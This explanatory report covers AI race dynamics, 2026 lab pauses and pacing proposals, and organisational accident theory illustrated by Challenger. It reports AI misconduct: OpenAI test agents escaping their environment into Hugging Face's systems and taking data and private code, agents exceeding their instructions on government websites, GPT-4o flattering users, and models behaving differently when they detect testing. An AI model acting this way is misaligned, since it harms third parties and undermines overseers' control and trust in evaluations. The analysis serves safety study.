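3. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, a weak team can seldom catch up by skimping on safety.

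Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows either team's capability. (A team may know its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is.) If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety from 1 to 0.8, it wins 68% of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.68 × 0.8 = 0.54. The other team's payoff drops to 0.32, which gives it a reason to cut its own safety.

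The cutting stops where the gain from a little less safety equals the loss. For n teams, reducing s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. The cost is ε times the team's existing chance of winning, 1/n. These balance when

s = µ/(e·n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The two teams therefore both settle at s = 0.5. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what both would get from total safety.

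Now suppose one team raises its safety to 0.7 while the other stays at 0.5. The safer team wins only 32% of the time, and its payoff falls to 0.22. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 44%. If the safer team instead raises its safety to the maximum, the chance of disaster is still 44%, because that team wins only one race in eight and its rival, still at 0.5, wins the rest.

### Rivals, enmity and information

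Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for two cases in which teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses s = x/(e·(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, which is just low enough that the runner-up would have to take too much risk to overtake it.

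Suppose two teams with e = 1 have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. With no information about capabilities, both choose a safety level of 0.5, the stronger team wins, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If each team knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.4 and 0.3, and the chance rises to 60%. If each knows both capabilities, the stronger team chooses a safety level of only 0.2, equal to its lead, and the chance rises to 80%.

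The table gives the chance of disaster averaged over all possible capabilities, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a larger µ. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can reduce it when µ is large and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then take risks and the winner of a crowded race is rarely weak. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

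Surprisingly, the risk in the model is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor anyone else's. Whether it is safer for them to know only their own or everyone's depends on the other parameters, as the second and fourth rows of the table show. The model is useful for showing which changes would raise or lower the risk, but its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure µ or e for real companies.

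### What the model leaves out

In the model, safety only slows a team down. In practice, customers will often pay for reliability, and a business that fears an agent will delete its files may choose a more careful product. Some safety work also improves the product directly, since an AI model that follows instructions properly is both safer and more useful. If these benefits halved the progress a team gives up for safety, the effect would be the same as doubling µ, which moves the two teams from the first row of the table to the last.

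Customers reward only the safety they can see. Many ChatGPT users preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o, and few people can tell whether a developer has secured the computers it trains its models on.

Liability is also missing. Suppose a team that causes a disaster has to pay a penalty L, measured on the same scale as the payoff of 1 for success. In the two-team game with no information, the safety level becomes

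s = 1/2 + L/(1 + L)

up to a maximum of 1. A penalty of 0.25 raises safety from 0.5 to 0.7, and a penalty of 1 is enough for total safety. The states' lawsuits against OpenAI could have this effect, as could the inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law. However, a penalty deters a company only if it expects somebody to trace the harm back to it, and no court can collect more than the company owns. Liability should therefore work better against frequent, moderate harms than against a catastrophe.

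Other omissions make the model too optimistic. Only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, but several developers now have AI systems in use, and any of them can cause harm. The game also takes place only once, so no developer can have an accident, learn from it and change course, which matters a great deal for interpreting the events of 2026.

### Signs of racing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of new models from months to days. OpenAI attributed this to more efficient testing, some of it automated. That may be partly true, but automated tests find only the problems that somebody thought to test for. Problems that develop slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, are also hard to find in a few days by any method.

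A clearer sign came in February 2026, when Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it means to have as its models become more capable. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the company had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but softened that language. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) describes the abandoned pledge as one to halt development if Anthropic failed to control its models' risks. In the race model, a team can't keep a promise to stop alone without losing ground to its rivals. A weaker promise doesn't necessarily mean weaker safety, though, and Anthropic did later delay a model.

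The same tension appeared in August, when OpenAI paused some of its training. Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This could be an honest technical judgement, but a company that wanted to use a rival's pause to catch up would say the same thing.

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profits over safety, according to *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that many staff no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models, and that some want training of new models to stop. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.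 Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these fears are. It also reports that both companies are holding back models far stronger than the ones they sell, which is some evidence that they aren't simply racing for customers. But a company can use such a model for its own AI research, so withholding it from the public may move the race inside the companies, where outsiders can see less of it.

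Some staff have left and spoken under their own names. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's worst partly through luck.

### Racing for good reasons

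A company can race its competitors without being greedy or reckless. Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before resigning in the summer of 2026. In an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) accepts that Anthropic's leaders and staff sincerely want to do good, and argues that this is part of the problem. If they believe their company is more likely than its competitors to handle AI well, they have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify.

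Zarkesh traces this through the company's changing strategy. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later it came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. The letter gives examples of safety policies giving way to competition, including the softened pause commitment and Anthropic's reversal of its decision to drop "zero data retention", an arrangement under which a developer keeps no record of a customer's exchanges.

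The letter also describes a feedback loop between Anthropic's strategy and its beliefs. Anthropic cites its distrust of other developers to justify pushing ahead, so it has an incentive to keep distrusting them. If its staff thought better of OpenAI, they would find it harder to defend their own speed. Zarkesh believes this has made Anthropic too hostile to competitors and to China, and has hampered cooperation.

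The race model can show how such distrust does damage even without any enmity. Take a team with e = 0 that wants only to avoid a disaster, and set µ = 1. It believes its one rival has a safety level of r. If it chose total safety, it would probably lose to a more dangerous team, so it does better to compromise. The chance of a good outcome is

r + (s − r)·(1 − (s − r))²/2

which is highest when s = r + 1/3 (or s = 1, if r is more than 2/3). The more careless the team thinks its rival is, the less careful it becomes. If two such teams each think the other's safety is 0.2, both choose 0.53 and the chance of disaster is 47%, although neither wants anything except safety. If each could see the other's true level, each would aim a third higher, and they would soon both reach total safety.

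This supports Zarkesh's reasoning but not every conclusion in the letter. If a rival really is careless, the compromise does reduce the risk, so a lot depends on whether Anthropic's low opinion of its competitors is accurate. Zarkesh's claim that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race depends on what other companies would have done without it, which nobody can observe. The letter also credits Anthropic with making sacrifices, such as bringing in outside evaluators and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

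The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, signed a statement in November, before Anthropic's stock market flotation, accusing the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026).

### The pauses

Developers sometimes pause important work despite competition. OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice within a few months. In its August announcement, the company said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the "great cost and delays" of the new security work.

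OpenAI had another reason to pause development. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its forthcoming model Astra. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a critical threshold needs adequate safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company denied that the new safeguards were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but said the incident had underlined the urgency. OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

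OpenAI's next pause, in late September, was broader, covering training and evaluation of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the decision hours after disclosing, on Friday 25 September, several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. The company said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

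During that pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a developer should have to document its safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A rule like this could make the next pause depend less on whether an accident has just happened.

Anthropic's main delay pushed back the first stage of training for its next frontier model by six weeks, and the company says no safety incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The same report says OpenAI's September pause hurt its competitive position.

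### Proposals for shared limits

Staff at AI companies say that competition discourages their employers from slowing down alone. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories describe "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

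Signing the letter committed nobody to slowing down, but it still matters because people who would welcome a joint slowdown may keep racing if they don't know that their rivals feel the same. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements between teams as a way out of a dangerous equilibrium. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, although agreement could be difficult. The US government has shown little interest in forcing a pause. President Trump told reporters that month that the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

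An agreement needs something to measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Models read text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The logarithm of perplexity, which researchers also call the loss, is the model's average surprise per token:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

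where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually came next, and so on for N tokens. A loss of 0.7 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 50%. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would commit to not crossing a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

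The formula makes it hard to compare companies when their models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 100 on a passage. If one splits it into 130 tokens, its loss per token is 0.77. If the other splits it into 160, its loss per token is 0.63, and a limit of 0.7 would stop only that model. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, as long as everyone used the same test passage. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

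Anthropic's reply came on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishes the company's own loss curve and welcomes the idea of shared measures, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details:

- Loss ignores what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
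- A company could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit at almost no cost.
- A limit on the first stage of training would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.

Kaplan suggests also tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

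Zarkesh had predicted that there would be reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism, and that Anthropic might struggle to separate them from its competitive interests. Kaplan's reply partly fits this prediction, since Kaplan objects to a rival's proposal and offers an alternative. But Anthropic also reciprocated OpenAI's gesture by publishing figures that such companies normally keep secret. The objection about reinforcement learning is good whatever the motive, and Pachocki concedes that perplexity misses some of the gains from reasoning. Both companies want to combine several measures, so they disagree less than it first appears.

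Publishing these figures is risky because, in the race model, telling teams about each other's capabilities can make the leader cut safety when the race is close. Unlike teams in the model, though, real companies can make agreements, and they need this kind of information to check that their rivals are complying. Disclosure is therefore much more likely to help if a limit follows it, which hasn't happened so far. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have called for shared standards so that careful companies don't lose out, but the Phoenix report notes that their plan lacks detail and doesn't mention government.

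### Weak racing or a response to shocks?

The pauses rule out the crudest version of the race argument, in which no company ever gives up speed for safety. But a delay of a few weeks is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model, which usually predicts that teams will put some effort into safety, though less than they would choose together.

| Slowdown | What came before it | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
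| OpenAI, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face incident and signs of critical hacking ability in Astra | Two weeks of reinforcement learning; the largest run for longer |
| OpenAI, late September | Agents exceeding their instructions on government websites | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| Anthropic, announced by late November | No incident, according to the company | Six weeks' delay to the first stage of training |

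OpenAI's record suggests that shocks affect its safety decisions. It had a written rule about critical capabilities before the Hugging Face incident, but it learned of Astra's abilities within weeks of that incident, so nobody can tell how strictly OpenAI would have applied the rule without the incident. Public pressure was also growing. On 9 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction, and attention to AI risk surged, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI's next pause came just over two weeks later.

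Anthropic's six-week delay is the best evidence that the pressure to race is weaker than critics claim, because it was the longest fixed delay and no accident at the company forced it. But it followed months of incidents across the industry and two pauses by Anthropic's main rival, and a developer loses less ground by slowing down when a competitor has just done the same.

A shock such as an accident can interrupt a race. Every company learns from it that skimping on safety is more dangerous than it thought. Lawsuits and regulation also become more likely, which has the same effect in the model as a larger penalty L. These effects may fade over time. On the present evidence, shocks explain OpenAI's pauses better than weak competition does. A long and costly delay after a year without shocks, while rivals carried on, would be a good reason to change that view.

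## How overstretched organisations miss warnings

A shock can make a company more careful, but earlier warnings could often have done so with much less harm. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied why organisations miss such warnings, mostly by reading the records of disasters in industries other than AI. Their theories differ on how many accidents an organisation can prevent, and therefore on what an AI developer should do about them.

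### Normal accidents

In 1979, over half the core of a reactor melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that some systems will have accidents like this however hard people try to prevent them. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are common. According to *Accidents, Normal*, his later summary of the theory, four things went wrong at the plant, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them. Together, the failures produced readings that were accurate but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

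Perrow thought that systems are prone to such accidents when they have both complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and coupling is tight when there is so little slack that one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. A plant with only 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and about 3.9 million possible sets of four, so no training course can cover them all.

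| | Simple interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear power plants |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing | Universities |

When a dam fails, it can kill thousands of people, but engineers can understand why it failed. Unexpected interactions are common in a university, but if a lecturer is ill, a colleague can teach the class or the students can wait.

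A system that is both tightly coupled and complex is hard to manage. Tight coupling calls for fast decisions from the top, where people can see the whole system, but complexity calls for discretion for operators lower down, who can make sense of small, odd failures. Perrow doubted that an organisation could combine the two, and wanted society to abandon or redesign the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

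Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider this too pessimistic because Perrow examines only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means adding backups and safety devices. They agree that such additions can backfire. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But engineers can instead remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling. They can also limit harm from causes they have not predicted, as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing why the ship might sink.

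### The incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner paid more attention to the years before an accident. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he compared public inquiries into three disasters and found several common causes. The organisations held rigid beliefs about what was dangerous, neglected complaints from outsiders, and were distracted by "decoy phenomena", Turner's term for problems that drew attention away from the real danger. Deliberate misuse may have been a decoy in OpenAI's safety tests of the GPT-4o update, which focused on it and missed the flattery.

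In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), Turner argued that disasters develop over time, through what *Disaster Incubation* describes as an interaction of cognitive and social factors. During this "incubation period", warnings accumulate but people ignore them, misread them or come to see them as normal. Turner's theory is more hopeful than Perrow's because a long incubation gives people time to act.

Missed warnings are easier to identify after a disaster than before it. An investigator who looks for them afterwards will nearly always find some, but organisations that had no disaster may have missed just as many. Perrow makes a similar complaint about accident investigations. If a plant had conditions A and B before an accident, investigators blame A and B, and nobody visits the plants that had both conditions and no accident.

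### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed, letting hot gas escape.

NASA, the US space agency, knew the booster seals were a problem. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, it had listed them since 1982 as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after finding further damage, it placed a formal constraint on future launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then waived the constraint six times in a row. The senior managers responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the several inches of paperwork certifying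 Challenger as ready to fly did not mention the seals.

The final warning came the day before the launch:

1. At about 2:30 p.m., engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, met to discuss a forecast of severe cold. They feared that cold O-rings would not seal properly.
2. At 5:45 p.m., they raised this with Marshall by telephone. Judson Lovingood, the deputy shuttle project manager there, understood them to be recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, understood only that they had questions. Lovingood suggested telling the manager of the whole shuttle programme, but Reinartz decided not to.
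3. At 8:45 p.m., a second call began. The engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA staff objected that gas had also leaked past the seals on a flight at 75°F (24°C).
4. Thiokol's team left the call to talk privately. One manager was famously told to take off his engineering hat and put on his management one, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts. The managers then reversed the advice without the engineers' agreement.
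5. Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning, at 36°F (2°C).

The engineers were right, but their evidence looked weak because it covered only the flights with damaged seals. In the full record, all four earlier flights with seals at 63°F (17°C) or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven flights with damage included the four coldest. The statistician Edward Tufte, whom Aerossurance cites, has argued that showing all the data could have changed the decision.

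### Normalisation of deviance and structural secrecy

The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first suspected misconduct at NASA. She says in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the Commission's report had made the agency's managers look like "amoral, calculating" people who took a reckless gamble. When she read the original records, she found that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and had followed it consistently.

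She explained the decision as normalisation of deviance, the process by which people come to accept repeated departures from a safety standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. The first damage to an O-ring surprised engineers, who studied it, applied a fix and judged the next flight acceptable. Each safe return made it easier to accept the next case of damage, until flying with damaged O-rings was routine.

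NASA's 24 flights without a loss before Challenger were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, there would still be a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. If the risk per flight were 1%, the chance of 24 safe flights would be 79%, so the record was only about twice as likely at the lower risk.

Vaughan also described structural secrecy, in which divisions of labour keep a warning from those who could act on it, even if nobody means to hide anything. If serious concerns have to pass through three managers, and each passes on 70% of those they hear, only 34% reach the top. A second, independent route with the same pass rate would raise this to 57%.

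NASA had other routes for warnings, but they failed too. A joint task force of engineers was studying the seals, but it did not report to the programme manager's level. Reviews before each flight covered earlier faults, but the one for Challenger left out the seals. The routes were not independent, because managers at Thiokol and Marshall believed the damage was not critical. Marshall's director, William Lucas, knew of Thiokol's concerns. He told the Commission that the "reporting chain" did not require him to pass them on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

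In 2003, a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) notes that foam had hit the shuttle on every mission, and that managers classed the damage as a maintenance issue. Engineers asked for satellite pictures of the wing, but managers refused. Sheila Widnall, a member of the investigation board, observed that engineers seemed to have to prove that a flight was unsafe, rather than safe as before, which was hard to do without the pictures.

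The Columbia case also shows that normalisation is avoidable. The board's staff found that NASA had halted launches to fix other faults during the same period, under the same conditions. Vaughan also found no direct evidence that schedule pressure affected decisions during Columbia's flight, although it had affected decisions about Challenger. Pressure and culture alone don't explain why people accepted the foam but not the other faults.

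Perrow does not count Challenger as a normal accident, because he thinks people made large, avoidable mistakes. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, since better communication could have saved Challenger but might not have helped the operators at Three Mile Island.

### What reliable organisations do differently

In the 1980s, researchers including Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which did dangerous work but seemed to have very few accidents. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can halt flights if they see a danger. Several people watch each landing, and crews train constantly and study near misses. The navy's hierarchy governs routine work, but when work gets busy, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem. Perrow doubted that an organisation could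 combine central and local control in this way.

Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, with strict rules for handing an aircraft from one controller to the next. It also keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous.

Dulac and colleagues argue that these cases support Perrow, because wide spacing and separate sectors are forms of loose coupling. A carrier in peacetime can also delay flights in bad weather with few consequences. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in such organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which was not true of NASA. The shuttle had a little over 4,000 critical components and, at any time, over 3,000 waivers for them that allowed it to fly with unresolved problems, so one more waiver would hardly have stood out.

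In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined which of the two theories better explained the record of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, since the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. In one case, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned this into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

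Sagan found that Perrow's theory fitted better. Training was often ineffective, and organisations protected their own interests instead of learning from accidents. Extra safety devices sometimes created new dangers, as the alarm did. But the test is not decisive, because both theories can explain why no American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and a supporter of high reliability theory could say that the officer on the runway was a safeguard that worked.

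### Applying the theories to AI

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues applied these ideas to AI in a 2023 overview that treats organisational failure as one of four main sources of catastrophic AI risk. They argue that developers cannot prevent every accident and should concentrate on stopping accidents from becoming catastrophes. They recommend habits from high-reliability organisations, such as studying near misses and encouraging staff to question assumptions, but warn that these won't be enough. In one of their examples, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of a reward, and a model meant to write helpful text was trained overnight to produce obscene text.

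They also use Challenger to argue that disasters happen without competitive pressure, because the space race was largely over by 1986. The example is weak because NASA was under severe pressure even without a rival. Flying more missions helped it win funding, and the faster schedule left less time for maintenance and testing.

The complex interactions that Perrow described are easy to find in AI. For example, changes to GPT-4o that had each looked good separately made the model flatter its users when they were combined. AI developers also lack the nearly complete technical knowledge that La Porte and Consolini described in organisations such as aircraft carriers, so copying a carrier's habits would give developers only part of its safety.

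Tight coupling depends more on what developers choose to do. OpenAI could have released the GPT-4o update more slowly, and it has since shown that it can stop a training run for weeks, whereas a reactor operator cannot pause a meltdown. The coupling is much tighter when an agent has access to live systems, or when outsiders get a copy of a model that nobody can take back.

Two other differences affect how well the shuttle comparison applies to AI companies. NASA had only 24 flights to learn from, whereas a chatbot company has an enormous number of conversations, although it may still miss harm that builds up slowly. Unlike an O-ring, a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so a run of good test results may be even weaker evidence of safety than a run of safe flights.

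### Working weeks of 90 hours

People who work very long hours may be worse at noticing warnings, and some AI staff work such hours. In August 2026 the BBC published interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to TechSpot, some at OpenAI and Anthropic said major pushes could last for weeks and involve more than 90 hours of work a week. Ninety hours a week is almost 13 hours a day with no day off. One former OpenAI employee reported working at least 70 hours in most weeks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to the BBC.

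Earlier reports also describe long hours. *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025) reported that top researchers and executives at the biggest AI laboratories regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. Many said they did so by choice, according to PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) reported a jump in weekend takeaway orders on company cards in San Francisco, which is some evidence that does not depend on interviews. But the orders came from many kinds of company and do not show how long anyone worked.

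The interviews contain accounts of working hours, but no evidence that long hours caused an accident. The people who spoke to reporters may also be unusual, and most of the reports concern researchers and engineers. The hours of staff who read alerts and review incidents matter more for missed warnings, and the interviews contain little about those hours.

AI tools may not relieve the strain. *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work* describes an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 employees. Those who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, often without being asked. If the same happens in safety teams, the time AI saves may go into new work instead of more careful checking.

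The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that contract workers at the launch site worked an unusual amount of overtime in January 1986. The Commission also cited a report that listed fatigue as a major factor in another incident at the site. The operators in that incident had been on duty for eleven hours, on their third day of 12-hour night shifts. This makes a link between fatigue and accidents plausible, although overtime did not damage Challenger's seals.

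### How hospitals tested the link

Comparing busy weeks with quiet ones at an AI company would not show whether long hours cause mistakes, because the busiest weeks come just before a launch, when there is also more that can go wrong. Researchers in American hospitals avoided this problem by randomly assigning doctors in training to different shift patterns, or by having the same units try each pattern.

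| Trial | Outcome | Longer or flexible shifts | Shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston intensive care (2004) | Serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 136.0 | 100.1 |
| FIRST, surgery (2016) | Patients who died or had serious complications | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| iCOMPARE, internal medicine (2019) | Patients who died within 30 days | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| ROSTERS, children's intensive care (2020) | Serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |

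In the Boston trial, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues found that junior doctors made serious errors 36% more often when they regularly worked shifts of 24 hours or more. But two large trials, FIRST and iCOMPARE, later found that giving hospitals more freedom over shift length did not worsen patients' outcomes. FIRST covered 117 training programmes and about 139,000 patients.

These results are compatible. Senior doctors and nurses catch many errors before a patient dies, so a rise in errors may not show up in the death rate. Longer shifts also mean fewer handovers, where information can get lost. But both large trials kept a limit of 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, and mainly tested how to arrange those hours, so they do not show that a 90-hour week is safe.

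ROSTERS found, surprisingly, that doctors made more errors on the shorter shifts. The hospitals had reduced the hours without reducing the work enough, so each doctor had an average of 8.8 patients instead of 6.7. After the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, the shorter shifts were no longer linked to more errors. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it shortened its reviewers' shifts but gave them the same number of alerts.

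A developer could run its own trial by randomly assigning review teams to different schedules and comparing how many planted alerts each team investigates. Anthropic used planted commands in a similar way to test human approval.

### Measuring strain

A company can also look for strain in its ordinary records.

| Sign | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered alerts | Alerts that nobody has investigated, and how long each has waited | Staff may close alerts without reading them |
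| Time to escalation | Hours from first noticing a problem to telling someone who can stop the work | An average leaves out problems that nobody escalated |
| Waived checks | Share of required checks that managers excuse, and repeated waivers of the same check | Managers may remove a check from the rules instead of waiving it |
| Turnover in safety teams | Share of staff who leave each year | A few departures from a small team may be chance |

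Waiting times can give an earlier warning than a growing backlog. If alerts arrive at random and the time needed for each one varies in the same way, a standard result from queueing theory gives

average time to deal with an alert = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

A team that can handle 50 alerts a week and receives 40 resolves each one an average of half a working day after it arrives. With 45 alerts a week the average is a full day, and with 49 it is a week. Going from 40 alerts to 49 is an increase of less than a quarter, but it makes the delay ten times as long. The team can still keep up at 49, so a manager who looks only at whether it clears its work will see nothing wrong. A safety team therefore needs some spare capacity to respond quickly.

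When a company measures how long concerns take to escalate, it should include those that never reached anyone with authority. Thiokol's engineers met to discuss the cold 21 hours before the Challenger launch, but the senior managers who approved the launch never heard their objection. An average based only on successful escalations would omit this case, the most important one. AI agents can do a great deal in 21 hours, so a developer needs much faster escalation for an event like the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

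Repeated waivers of the same check deserve more attention than the same number spread across different minor checks, which may mean little. Mulloy waived the same constraint six times in a row, a sign that people had stopped treating it as a constraint. A simple safeguard is to require approval from someone more senior each time a manager waives the same check again. This would also have brought the warning about the seals to people outside Marshall.

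Turnover matters partly because people who leave take their knowledge with them. If 30% of a safety team leaves each year, only about a third of the original members remain after three years. Newcomers may never have known the original standard, and may mistake a long-running exception for the rule. The reasons for leaving also matter. People who leave because managers ignored their warnings reduce staffing no more than people who leave for better pay, but their departures are also evidence about the company's safety.

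## The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could hack, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the agents' full ability. The agents obtained some of Hugging Face's internal data and four private collections of its code, but OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

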